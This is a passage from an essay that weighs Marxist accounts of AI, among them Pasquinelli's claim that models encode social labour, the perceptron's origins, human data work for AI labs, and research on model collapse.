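Some Marxists think nobody should build a theory on the fragment. The former trade union negotiator Martin Spence, in *Marx against Marx*, argues that the general intellect is a side issue in it. Every society has general knowledge, and the novelty in 1858 was a system of machinery that could absorb that knowledge and put it to work on an unprecedented scale. Spence also shows that Marx used "productive force" very loosely in these notebooks, so the phrase "direct force of production" means less than it seems to. He regards the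 whole passage as a failed thought experiment, in which Marx pushed the idea of fixed capital to its limit and left out trade, particular industries and the workers' own struggles. Marx was also writing newspaper articles at the time about the real crisis of 1857–58, in which he discussed debt, unsold goods and failing banks.

The German scholar Michael Heinrich (2013), in *The 'Fragment on Machines'*, criticises the argument step by step. Marx assumes that machines will go on replacing direct labour without limit. But a capitalist buys a machine only if it costs less than the wages it saves. If a machine costs 20,000 and makes 10,000 pieces before it wears out, it adds 2 to the cost of each piece. If it saves an hour's work on each piece, it is worth buying when an hour's wage is 3, but not when it is 1.50.

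Marx then says that labour is no longer the great source of "wealth", but Heinrich points out that this word can mean two things. If it means useful things, labour was never their only source, because soil and tools contribute too. If it means value, labour is still the source, because value also includes the past labour that went into the machines. Value is a social average, so it was never determined by the hours one person works. Even if a product contains very little labour, its value can still be measured in the same unit. And even if value did become hard to measure, it isn't clear why that would make capitalism collapse.

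Heinrich thinks Marx missed these gaps because he was expecting a revolution. The crisis soon passed, capitalism came out of it stronger, and by 1867 Marx had a better account of why capitalists reduce the labour in their products. Suppose people work eight hours a day and the goods they live on take four hours to produce, leaving four hours of surplus. If new machines halve the labour in those goods, two hours are enough to cover the wage and the surplus rises to six, so the capitalist gains even though each product is worth less. Marx called this relative surplus value. In this account, reducing labour is an ordinary way for capitalists to make money, whereas the *Grundrisse* had treated it as a fatal contradiction.

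The fullest reply is Wolfgang Fritz Haug's dictionary entry, available as Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung's *General Intellect* (2024). Haug reads Marx as looking for tendencies and possibilities in the industry of his day rather than describing a finished state. A worker who only supervises needs self-regulating machines, which hardly existed in 1858, so that part of the fragment was a good forecast. Haug also notes that the sentence on the general intellect has a double line beside it in the manuscript, which is slight evidence against treating it as a passing remark. But he does not side with Virno, and quotes the Italian writer Rossana Rossanda's observation that the general intellect soon turns into dead labour.

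Marx did not forget about living people as completely as Virno claims. Near the end of the passage, he discusses how free time develops a person's abilities and mentions a kind of "fixed capital being man himself". Haug points to a later line about the developed human being, "in whose head exists the accumulated knowledge of society".

Virno argues that knowledge became the main productive force, as the fragment predicted, but that capital continued to measure by labour time and did not collapse. This defence gives up the prediction of collapse, which is the part of the fragment that Heinrich attacks. Heinrich accepts that *Capital* repeats much of the fragment's description, including the worker whose special skill is tiny beside the science built into the machinery. His objections are decisive against the collapse of value, but they don't show any limit on how much knowledge a machine can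 contain. Spence thinks the fragment has little to offer debates about the knowledge economy, but his reading suits AI rather well. If the new thing in 1858 was machinery that absorbs what a society knows, a language model is a more striking example than a spinning machine.

### Group minds, libraries and markets

For Marx's argument, the general intellect need only be knowledge and skill that shape how people produce. Although he writes of social life coming under its "control", it need not be a group mind with beliefs and aims over and above those of its members. Engineering knowledge, for example, determines where a railway can climb a hill, but it has no aims. The collective worker looks more like a mind, but the capitalist supplies its will. Neither concept therefore describes an agent. If a machine that held the general intellect were also an agent, something else would have to explain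 its aims.

A library also differs from the general intellect because the knowledge in it has no effect until somebody reads it. Marx was interested in knowledge already in use, as in a telegraph that carries messages for people who know no physics. Virno goes further and excludes books from the general intellect altogether.

The closest rival to the idea of the general intellect is the economist Friedrich Hayek's account of the market. Hayek argued in 1945 that knowledge of local circumstances is scattered among millions of people and that no central planner could collect it. Prices coordinate these people instead. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and its users buy less, without having to know about the mine. Hayek's market lets people coordinate without sharing what they know, whereas the general intellect is knowledge that people share or have built into common machinery. Virno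 draws a similar contrast between money, which makes different things comparable, and social knowledge, which gives people the premises for doing different things. Alquati would have agreed with Hayek that local knowledge is important, but at Olivetti he watched a firm collect it.

### What a language model could hold

The collective worker is an arrangement of people at work, not a body of knowledge, so a language model cannot contain it. A model can only take over some or many of its jobs. The general intellect of Marx's "Fragment on Machines" describes language models much better. If what matters is the social knowledge that machinery has absorbed, then a model trained on a large share of the world's writing has absorbed a great deal of it, which is why Pasquinelli can describe such models as a mechanised general intellect.

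Virno's version of the general intellect is harder to build into a machine, partly because much of it is never written down. But writing can follow rules that it almost never states. English speakers say "a lovely little old house" and not "an old little lovely house", though few of them could explain why. A model can learn this order from the sentences alone, through next-token prediction. Text is a worse guide to how a press feels when the metal is too thick, and a model that learns only from text will miss whatever never shows up there. Cameras and sensors can record some of what text leaves out, including much of the unwritten code that drivers follow.

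Virno would answer that the general intellect is a faculty, and that nobody can store a faculty as a library stores a book. This is true, but a model trained on the products of an ability may acquire some of the ability itself. Virno's own example, the speaker who says something new, shows this, because language models now produce new sentences in almost every conversation. One could object that they only draw on what other people have said, but Virno's speaker also relies on a language that belongs to everybody.

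Virno also holds that the general intellect is inseparable from "the interaction of a plurality of living subjects". If "living" is part of the definition, no model can hold the general intellect, just as no recording can be a live performance. But this wouldn't prevent a model from doing the same work, so it doesn't support the exclusion claim. Virno has a stronger point if he means that people who work together keep inventing new words, shortcuts and understandings. A model trained last year doesn't contain this year's, which is why Pasquinelli argues that models need a constant supply of fresh data to keep up with the collective worker. This shows that a model's knowledge goes out of date, but not that a model is unable to hold such knowledge.

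## How a neural network can be said to encode social labour

If a language model has absorbed much of what a society knows, we should be able to explain how it acquired that knowledge and what form the knowledge takes in the model. Pasquinelli writes that machine learning models "encode a concretion of social relations and collective behaviors". His historical argument rests largely on one machine, the perceptron, which the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised in 1957.

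### The perceptron

The perceptron was the first artificial neural network that learned from examples. Rosenblatt developed it at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, and the US Navy paid for the project because it wanted machines that could pick out targets in photographs, radar and sonar. He first simulated the perceptron on an IBM computer, where after fifty trials it could tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The hardware version, the Mark I, followed in 1960.

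The Mark I had three layers. A grid of 400 photocells took in the picture. Fixed wiring connected these to 512 "association units", each of which switched on if its incoming signals added up to more than a threshold. The association units fed eight output units through 4,096 (512 × 8) connections, and the machine learned by adjusting the strengths, or weights, of these connections.

Suppose a toy version has three association units and one output unit. A square on the left switches on units 1 and 2, and a square on the right switches on units 2 and 3. The output unit adds up the weights of the units that are on, and gives 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. The correct output is 1 for "left" and 0 for "right". All three weights start at 0.

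1. The left square gives a total of 0, so the output is 0, which is wrong. The machine raises the weights of units 1 and 2, and the weights become 1, 1, 0.
2. The right square gives a total of 1, so the output is 1, which is also wrong. The machine lowers the weights of units 2 and 3, and the weights become 1, 0, −1.
3. The left square now gives 1 and the right square gives −1. Both outputs are correct and the weights stop changing.

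Each picture here is a list of three numbers, (1, 1, 0) for left and (0, 1, 1) for right. Such a list is a vector and can be treated as a point in space. The final weights describe a flat boundary with the two points on opposite sides. If a flat boundary exists that separates two classes of pictures, the procedure will find one in a finite number of steps.

Pasquinelli regards this use of points in a space of many dimensions as Rosenblatt's real invention, and thinks it has been central to machine learning ever since. He says the space had 400 dimensions, one for each photocell. But in his own description of the Mark I, the adjustable weights came after the association units, so each boundary lay in a space of 512 dimensions, one for each association unit.

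### What Rosenblatt took from psychometrics

Pasquinelli traces the method to psychometrics, the statistical measurement of abilities and personality. For his doctorate at Cornell, Rosenblatt gave students a questionnaire about their childhoods and turned the answers into lists of numbers that he could compare. Pasquinelli suggests that towards the end of this work Rosenblatt "probably" noticed that a table of test scores looks like a digital image, and began to think of treating images the same way. This matters to the labour theory because psychometrics also produced the IQ test, which helped to sort people into grades of worker. If Pasquinelli is right, AI began as the automation of a tool for ranking people. In the 2025 lecture, Pasquinelli drops the "probably" and states that Rosenblatt adopted the techniques from psychometrics.

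The dates make this plausible, since Nagy (2011) puts the thesis in 1956 and the first perceptron report in January 1957. Dobson and Mosteirin (2025) describe the thesis in detail in *perceptron*. Rosenblatt contacted 300 Cornell undergraduates, paid them three dollars each, and got 201 sets of answers. He wanted to relate many features of their upbringing to many features of their personality at once, which would soon have overwhelmed the computers of the day. He therefore invented a statistical shortcut and built a machine, the EPAC, that read the answer sheets in pairs and compared them. Pasquinelli quotes a magazine report that the EPAC took two seconds to solve a problem that would take fifteen minutes on a desk machine.

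The EPAC could not learn, but Dobson and Mosteirin think that building it helped Rosenblatt imagine a computer that would learn from a series of samples. He was certainly used to treating people as lists of numbers and had already automated a job that human calculators did in psychology laboratories. But the EPAC compared two lists by a fixed procedure, whereas the perceptron changed its own weights until it stopped making mistakes. The thesis doesn't explain where he got that idea.

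Rosenblatt's own explanation of the perceptron comes from brain science. In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) bases his theory on the work of Friedrich Hayek, the cyberneticians Albert Uttley and Ross Ashby, and the psychologist Donald Hebb, who thought that brain cells form working groups through repeated use. He says he chose probability theory over symbolic logic because nobody knows the exact wiring of a brain, so a model of one has to work even if many of its connections are random. In his laboratory's magazine, Rosenblatt (1958) wrote that the machine came from a search for the physical mechanisms behind human experience and intelligence. In a later book, Rosenblatt (1962) called the perceptron "first and foremost a brain model".

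Dobson and Mosteirin suspect that Rosenblatt's 1962 statement was defensive, since other scientists had been attacking the project for years. But he had said much the same in 1958, when he was still promoting the machine. Pasquinelli's account remains a conjecture, though it could be right, because inventors do not always know where they got an idea.

Even if the conjecture is correct, it concerns mathematics more than labour. Rosenblatt's questionnaire covered whether students' mothers had criticised them and whether their fathers had scolded them, but it did not measure their skill at any job.

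The perceptron's purpose offers a better link to labour. Dobson and Mosteirin think that Cold War defence funding was the main influence on early machine learning, and the armed forces wanted to automate slow, skilled work such as interpreting aerial photographs. Pasquinelli calls such work the "labour of perception". The wish to automate it explains why the Navy paid for the perceptron, but not the machine's design. Babbage could copy the clerks' procedure because de Prony had broken it into steps. Nobody had broken down the work of interpreting photographs in this way, and Rosenblatt did not try to.

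### Hayek's classifying mind

Hayek, best known for his account of prices, also published a theory of the mind, *The Sensory Order*, in 1952. He held that the mind works by classifying, and he defined a class as events that have the same effect on the nervous system, whether or not they are physically alike. He compared this to a telephone exchange in which each of many incoming wires rings one of several bells, and signals that ring the same bell belong to the same class. The perceptron's output units work like the bells. Rosenblatt wrote that he had found Hebb's and Hayek's work the "most suggestive".

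Pasquinelli argues that this is how the market shaped AI. He writes that "a competitive market network" gave form to Hayek's neural networks, and quotes a 1977 remark in which Hayek compared the flow of impulses in the brain to a stock of capital. But in the same chapter he also argues the reverse, that Hayek got his idea of the market from neurologists who believed that the brain spreads each ability over many regions. Hayek had worked for one of them, Constantin von Monakow, in 1920, 25 years before his essay on prices. These dates suggest that the influence ran from brain science to economics.

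Pasquinelli is more convincing about what a network's outputs mean. Nothing inside the perceptron makes an output stand for "apple". People decide that, and they pass on their society's existing convention by correcting the machine. He therefore calls a neural network "an extroverted machine". This describes learning from labels well, but even the Mark I could do more than that. According to its manual, which he quotes, it could also sort patterns on a basis "of its own forming".

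### Resemblance and cause

Kohlbry (2024), in *Marc Kohlbry reviews The Eye of the Master*, makes a similar complaint about the whole second half of the book. He finds that it shows a conceptual resemblance between neural networks and free-market ideas of self-organisation, but that the material on the perceptron does not "concretely explain" how social relations drive technology. He also thinks Pasquinelli partly undercuts his own introduction by accepting that AI takes its form from artificial neural networks. Kohlbry would have liked more on how methods of managing workers developed alongside algorithms.

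Pasquinelli replied the following month. He was angriest about a different sentence, in which Kohlbry said the book was not geared towards "elevating the voices" of the people these technologies harm. He answered that he had written a socio-technical history, not an ethnography, to credit workers with knowledge that historians of science usually ignore. He attributed the disagreement to a split among Marxists. He said Kohlbry belongs with the "value-form" theorists, who start from money and commodities, while he himself starts from work.

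The reply warns both sides against arguing from likeness. One of its examples is Franz Borkenau, who claimed in the 1930s that the division of labour had directly produced the mechanical view of nature. Henryk Grossmann objected that Borkenau had left out the economic and technological steps in between. Pasquinelli agrees with Grossmann, but Kohlbry makes more or less the same objection to Pasquinelli, and the reply does not supply the missing steps between the division of labour and the perceptron.

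In *The Social Dialectics of AI*, a more sympathetic review in the socialist magazine *Monthly Review*, Omodeo accepts the genealogy. On that basis, he suggests that psychometrics can be seen as AI's "original sin", and that bias in classifying people is part of AI's structure. Many classifiers are biased, but their ancestry isn't a good explanation. A perceptron that sorts squares from circles has the same ancestry but no bias against people. Whatever its ancestry, any method that learns from labels is likely to pick up the prejudices of the people who label the examples.

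Gary Hall's *30-Second Book Review No.3* is a mock prompt for writing Pasquinelli's book. One instruction is to "foreclose the question of the politics of artificial intelligence in advance" by relying on a nineteenth-century theory. Another is not to let machine intelligence unsettle existing ideas of politics, technology and labour. The parody identifies a real weakness, because someone already convinced that every machine copies a division of labour will not learn much from a new one. Pasquinelli might not mind the political part of this criticism. In the 2025 lecture he says that any theory of automation is "a space of political intervention" and can help to shape the technology itself.

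### Where people enter the training

What a present-day language model encodes depends on how developers make it, so it cannot be inferred from the perceptron's history. People contribute work at several points in that process.

The first is the text, which people wrote as books, web pages and computer code long before the network was trained, and nearly always for some other reason. Someone who explained on a forum how to bleed a radiator, for example, was trying to help a stranger. Engineers then choose among the sources, remove duplicates and filter out rubbish.

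Next, a program splits the text into tokens. One common method starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the adjacent pair that occurs most often. "The" soon becomes one token, while a rare word such as "Gesamtarbeiter" stays in several pieces. The splits depend on how people write, and no linguist chooses them. The model assigns each token a vector, often a list of thousands of numbers. The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them so that words people use in similar ways end up with similar vectors.

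Pasquinelli calls the token the unit that measures collective knowledge in AI, and adds that firms use it to price the small tasks they automate. He is right about the pricing, but the number of tokens in a text does not measure the work that went into it. A line of a proof that took a mathematician a year can contain as many tokens as a line of abuse that someone wrote in five seconds.

In next-token prediction, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token the writer used, so a probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 2.3 and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.1. Training lowers the average penalty over billions or trillions of tokens, and nobody has to label the text at this stage.

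A model with only this training continues a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it on examples of good answers that people have written. Image models often need pictures that people have labelled with words such as "cat". Pasquinelli points out that ImageNet relied heavily on workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

People also rate answers by picking the better of two. Developers use many such choices to train a second model that scores answers. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)), where a and b are the answers' scores. This is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and about 73 per cent when A leads by one point. The language model then learns by reinforcement to produce high-scoring answers. Dobson and Mosteirin see this as a remnant of the psychology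 of reward and punishment that Rosenblatt grew up with. Developers can also have other models do some of the rating, using principles that people have written.

Finally, people design the tasks and checks for reinforcement learning. They contribute much less at this stage than at the earlier ones. They supplied the work itself in the text and an opinion of someone else's work in the ratings, but here they supply only a test.

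### Three senses of "encode"

The claim that a model encodes social labour may mean only that its data came from labour. This can be checked against a record of the data's sources, and it is plainly true of language models. It is a weak claim, though, because the contents of a rubbish tip also came from labour. It is also only partly true of some other neural networks. If a network learns to forecast rain from satellite readings, people had to build the satellite, but the patterns encoded in the network's weights come from the weather.

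Pasquinelli's "structural isomorphism" amounts to a stronger claim, that the model's structure resembles a division of labour. In mathematics, an isomorphism matches the parts of one thing with the parts of another so that the relations among those parts also match. For Babbage's engine, one can list the matches column by column.

To do the same for a language model, one would have to say which parts of the network correspond to which jobs. One would also have to show that disabling a part disrupts the corresponding job more than the others, and that the match comes from how people had organised the work. Pasquinelli does not list these correspondences. In the book he describes a neural network as a "non-isomorphic" model, because no part of it resembles the knowledge it encodes. In the lecture he avoids the problem by stating that "all knowledge is a division of labour at large", which makes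 the claim true by definition.

Pasquinelli's phrase "the automation of automation" makes the structural claim harder to defend. He applies it especially to foundation models, large models that developers train on very broad data and then use for many tasks. He notes that the same model can control a robot arm or translate between languages. But people organise factory work and translation quite differently, so the network's layout cannot be a copy of both. If such a model encodes labour, it does so in the values of its parameters. Some recent models do contain parts called "experts", only a few of which process any given token. Engineers chose this workshop-like arrangement mainly to save computation, and the experts develop their specialities during training.

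The third possible meaning is that the model reproduces what workers know how to do. One could test this by giving a model and a group of workers the same new jobs and asking judges to mark the results without knowing who did which. A model that translates as well as professionals has acquired a skill that translators have, but may not have acquired their way of doing it. Pasquinelli mentions image networks that tell a cat from an elephant by relying more on the texture of fur and skin than on shape. If people shown a cat with an elephant's skin call it a cat and a network classifies it as an elephant, the network has learned to get the same results as people by another method.

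Employers mostly care about this third sense, and so should anyone who wonders how capable these systems might become. The origin of the data matters more for deciding whom a model's owners should thank or pay. The labour theory of automation depends on the structural sense, which has the least evidence.

### Calculating "eigencapital"

In his 2025 lecture, Pasquinelli also proposes the ratio between an AI model's number of parameters and the size of its dataset as an index of how living labour turns into dead labour. He calls this ratio "eigencapital", a word he takes from the sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy, who use it for a set of figures that sums up a person's position in society, rather like a credit score with many dimensions.

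This claim is easy to check because some developers publish both figures. The table gives them for four downloadable models, three from Meta and one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The last column shows each model's score, before any training to follow instructions, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Parameters per 1,000 tokens | MMLU score |
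|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 46 | 63.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 0.5 | 66.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 4.7 | 79.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 45 | 87.1% |

The ratio does not track ability. LLaMA 65B and DeepSeek-V3 have almost the same eigencapital, but their scores are nearly 24 points apart. Llama 3 8B scores slightly higher than LLaMA 65B, though its ratio is almost ninety times smaller.

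The ratio does not track labour either. The two Llama 3 models learned from the same text, so the same writers' work went into both, yet one has about nine times the eigencapital of the other. The ratio also rises as the data shrink, so an enormous model trained on a single sentence would have the most eigencapital. It also isn't obvious which parameters to count. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only 37 billion of its parameters on any one token, and counting only those lowers its figure from 45 to 2.5.

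The ratio of parameters to training tokens mostly reflects a choice about costs. As a rule of thumb, about fifty parameters per 1,000 tokens gives the best model for a fixed training budget. But a small model is cheaper to run, so a firm that expects many users may prefer to train a smaller one for much longer. Measuring the labour in a model would require estimating the hours people spent on its text, labels, ratings and tasks.

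### The argument from origin

The idea that AI encodes social labour suggests an argument against independent machine intelligence. It can be set out in four steps:

1. AI comes from social labour.
2. Whatever comes from social labour has only the intelligence that people put into it.
3. An independent intelligence must have some intelligence of its own.
4. Therefore AI cannot be an independent intelligence.

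Pasquinelli comes close to this when he describes artificial general intelligence as "a statistical illusion projected by data". He says the "master algorithm" that engineers dream of exists only as a social form.

The first premise is broadly true of language models if it refers to where their data and design came from. The third is more or less a definition. The argument therefore depends on the second, which is much more doubtful.

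Knowing where a network's training examples came from isn't enough to tell how far it can go beyond them. A concert recording contains only notes that the orchestra played, but that is because of how recording works, and training works differently. The toy perceptron ended with the weights 1, 0 and −1. If somebody now shows it a smaller square that switches on unit 1 alone, the total is 1, so it outputs "left", although nobody ever showed it that picture or told it the answer. This is a very small step beyond its examples, and only tests can show how large such steps can get.

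The second premise would also apply to people. Children learn to speak and count from others, and they get most of their concepts the same way. Pasquinelli should be especially ready to accept this, because he writes that intelligence, natural or artificial, is "extroverted, contextual, and situated by constitution". So either a social origin doesn't rule out having intelligence of one's own, or nobody has any and AI lacks nothing that people have.

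A defender could answer that society only shapes people, who are born with brains that no engineer designed, whereas people designed the computer and the training procedure and wrote the text. But it is hard to see why the inborn part of a person should be the source of independence. Children who grow up with almost no human contact do not become unusually independent thinkers, and many of them barely learn to talk. Designing something also doesn't guarantee that it will do what its designers want.

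A better reply concerns what happens after the learning. Adults can earn a living, quarrel with their teachers and help change the language they were taught, whereas Pasquinelli thinks a model will always need people to supply it with new data and keep it running. If he is right, this would seriously limit the model's independence. But his claim does not follow from the fact that people wrote the text the model learned from.

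## Dependence on living labour

A model that learned from people might still need them, because it goes out of date unless developers keep supplying it with fresh data. In the 2025 lecture, Pasquinelli concludes from this that automation in any form "is never autonomous".

The book makes a similar claim about workers. Turing expected the computer to replace both its "masters" and its "servants". Pasquinelli replies that AI has mostly replaced the masters, meaning managers, and that workers "are needed (and always will be)" to produce its data. Workers also have to maintain AI systems by filtering content, checking security and evaluating what the models do.

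The sociologist Casilli (2025), in *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the "Sisyphean reality" of machine learning. The more human work AI is meant to automate, he argues, the more human data it needs. Models are trained on past data, so they need people's help with new situations and changing social norms. He is a little more cautious than Pasquinelli, and says only that complete automation "may be an unattainable goal".

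Their argument runs as follows:

1. AI needs a continuing supply of human data, judgement and upkeep.
2. Nothing that needs such a supply is autonomous.
3. Therefore AI cannot become autonomous.

This doesn't follow as it stands, because the first line is about the present and the last is about every possible future. Road transport needed a continuing supply of horses in 1890, but that need later ended. The need for people supports the exclusion claim only if it is unavoidable and prevents a machine from acting independently.

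### Who does the work

AI needs people at present. For *Ghost Work* (2019), the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri surveyed and interviewed people in the United States and India who did small online jobs through four platforms. Customers often assume that software does these jobs. If an Uber driver shaves off his beard, for example, his selfie may no longer match the photo on file, and a worker in India may have a few minutes to decide whether it is the same man. Gray and Suri describe a "paradox of automation's last mile", in which each advance in software makes new services possible, which then need people for other tasks.

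James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant's *Feeding the Machine* (2024) draws on hundreds of interviews from more than ten years of fieldwork. It follows individual workers, including a data annotator in Uganda and a technician in an Icelandic data centre. Interviews are a good way to find out what this work is like, but we can't use them to measure how much worse the models would be without it.

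Casilli also counts much unpaid activity as labour. Some websites ask visitors to prove they are human by picking out objects in pictures, and have used the answers to improve image recognition, including for Waymo's cars. He calls the unnoticed part of any job "inconspicuous production" and thinks it is especially hard to automate because nobody has written down how to do it. His example of a question that defeats a model is how many feet fit in a shoe, which comes from a 2020 paper about GPT-3. Today's chatbots answer it easily.

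Much of the paid work used to be very cheap. Casilli cites a 2023 report in *Time* that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers paid less than $2 an hour. Recruiters now advertise up to $400 an hour for a civil rights lawyer, $170 for a condensed matter physicist and $120 for a software engineer, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Experts make up 30 per cent of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

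*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains why the labs wanted experts. Training on people's ratings had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Programming was an exception because a computer can check whether code runs. A computer can't check a financial analysis or an advertisement this way, so AI companies spent billions of dollars on professionals who could write detailed criteria for good work.

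One of these workers, called Katya in the article, had moved into content marketing and then found that AI had automated much of it. She joined a project in which several hundred people wrote questions for a chatbot, composed ideal answers and listed everything that made an answer ideal. Each task took hours. She liked the work and the pay, but the project stopped after two days, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it had been cancelled.

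Katya worked for Mercor, a San Francisco company that sells training data to AI developers. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). This averages about $133 each a day, which the civil rights lawyer earns in twenty minutes, so either the highest rates are not typical or most contractors get only a few hours of work.

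*Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), by Mercor's chief executive, Foody, puts the company's network at more than five million experts. If 30,000 of them are working at any one time, that is fewer than one in a hundred. Marx called people who wait for work like this an industrial reserve army. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes these workers in similar terms, as professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who need a second income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find work.

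Foody also writes that demand for specialised human knowledge "compounds" as models improve, which is nearly what Casilli says. Foody's company, Mercor, sells that knowledge, so its customers' spending is better evidence than his claim. According to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which relays a report in The Information, Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91 per cent came from companies that develop foundation models, and about two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to contractors. The labs would be unlikely to spend this much on something they could generate at the same quality.

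So the first premise is true of 2026, and Casilli was right that better models have not ended the demand for human work. But the kind of work has changed. A person who labels a picture produces one example, whereas a lawyer's list of criteria can be used to score thousands of attempts. Total spending on human work can therefore rise even as each training step uses less of it.

### Getting the work from machines

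AI developers have also been looking for ways to rely on fewer people. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, in which a language model did part of the human raters' job. The model criticised and rewrote its own answers to follow a short list of written principles. It then chose the less harmful of two answers. People still wrote the principles and judged which answers were helpful.

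In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google compared human and AI feedback. They used human ratings to train one model to summarise texts and AI ratings to train another. People preferred the first model's summaries to those of the model before this training 73 per cent of the time, and the second model's 71 per cent of the time. For this fairly simple task, AI ratings could replace human ratings with almost no loss.

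Synthetic data, which a model generates, can also replace some human examples. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes such data as central to the development of language models and cites work by Jiaxin Huang and colleagues at Google. They had a model answer each of a set of school mathematics problems many times, kept the reasoning that led to its most common answer, and trained the model on that reasoning. Its accuracy on the test rose from 74.4 to 82.1 per cent, although nobody had told it the right answers. The method works because wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so the most common answer is likely to be right. People had written the problems, but the improvement required no further work from them.

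In *Toward a Political Economy of Synthetic Data* (2022), the Marxist media scholar James Steinhoff argues that companies want synthetic data partly because people and regulators resist surveillance. He also thinks it fits a deeper tendency of capital to free its circuit from dependence on human beings. Synthetic data cuts the link between data and the people it used to come from, and so helps automate the production of automation technology.

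Steinhoff therefore starts from the same tradition as Pasquinelli but sees capital moving in the opposite direction. He is describing a tendency, which may never run to completion. But a Marxist who thinks capital always tries to get rid of workers needs a reason to be sure it will fail in this case.

The upkeep of AI is also being automated. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, including much of the software for building and testing the next models. Foody reports that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, so even a company that sells human expertise has automated a lot of its own office work. People still build the power stations and replace failed chips. This physical work will probably be slower to automate, but nothing in the labour theory makes automating it impossible. Pasquinelli's account of driving implies that a machine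 can learn manual skills as well.

茄子 reports that some researchers expect simulated software environments to replace human feedback for certain tasks, because a model can practise in them without anyone rating each attempt. In July 2026, Mercor announced that it was buying Deeptune, a company that builds such environments. People still have to design them, at least for now.

### Model collapse

Pasquinelli's argument depends on AI being unable to supply all its own data. He thinks it can't do so because of what researchers call model collapse, which he defines in the lecture as the declining performance of models that learn from AI output instead of genuine data. He argues that as people publish more AI text on the web, developers will find it harder to get uncontaminated material. He treats the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as the dividing line.

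A small example shows how collapse works. Suppose a model learns from ten sentences, nine of which use the word "big" and one "vast". It will use "vast" a tenth of the time. If it now writes ten sentences to train its successor, there is a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) that none will contain "vast". The successor will then never use the word, and neither will any model that learns from it. If the word survives the first round, it can still be lost in a later one. Eventually every sentence will use the same word, and there is a 90 per cent chance that it will be "big".

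*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) reports the same result for language models that learn only from each other. The causes can include chance omissions, a model that cannot represent the data exactly, and training that does not find the best version of the model. Rare words and unusual cases disappear first, while common patterns become more common.

Pasquinelli relies on an experiment that Ilia Shumailov and colleagues report in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024). They took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia text. That model wrote a replacement for the whole collection by continuing short passages of it. They trained a new copy of OPT-125m on the replacement, had it write another, and so on. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church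 architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Shumailov and colleagues also tried keeping a random 10 per cent of the original text in every round, and the models got only slightly worse. This matters for Pasquinelli's argument because the bad results come from throwing away all the human text, which no developer has any reason to do.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models in rounds, either replacing the old data each time or adding the new data to it. They tested language models on children's stories, and other kinds of model on molecules and photographs of faces. Performance declined when they replaced the data but not when they let it accumulate.

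They also proved a version of this result for linear regression, which fits a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) to data. Suppose the first model's error is 1. If each model learns only from its predecessor's output, every round adds another 1, and the error after ten rounds is 10. If the data accumulate, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the total, and it adds at most the square of that, or a hundredth, to the error. The error after ten rounds is then at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100, or about 1.55. It never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds there are.

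Researchers still disagree about how far this protection extends. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes both an argument that accumulation only delays collapse and work in which the error levels off even when each model learns from just a sample of the accumulated data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable under complete replacement for one simple kind of model, but notes that even 1 per cent of real data changes this result. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), by contrast, 10 per cent of fresh data per round was too little to stop errors from building up in a type of model often used for images. *ForTIFAI* (2025) studies a more realistic case, in which new human data keep arriving but make up a shrinking share of the total, and measures how many rounds a model lasts before its performance falls below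 a set level.

Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. In a 2025 position paper, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions in the research and argued that the most alarming forecasts assume conditions that don't match how developers work. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* counts a model as collapsed if it does much worse than one that learned from the same amount of natural data.

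Suppose that adding a million AI-written sentences to a training set lowers a model's error rate from 10 to 9 per cent, while a million human sentences would have lowered it to 5 per cent. By that definition, the model may have collapsed even though it improved. It has not collapsed for Pasquinelli's purposes, because he is talking about decline.

### Are models already getting worse?

In the November 2025 lecture, Pasquinelli also claims, without giving measurements, that model collapse has begun and that language models are "increasingly struggling to generate consistent outputs" because of it. He takes this as a sign that AI's social order is in decline.

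Developments over the following year contradicted him. The leading models of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They still make mistakes, and their prose can be repetitive, perhaps partly because they are trained on AI text. But new models do much better than old ones, and in a general decline they would do worse.

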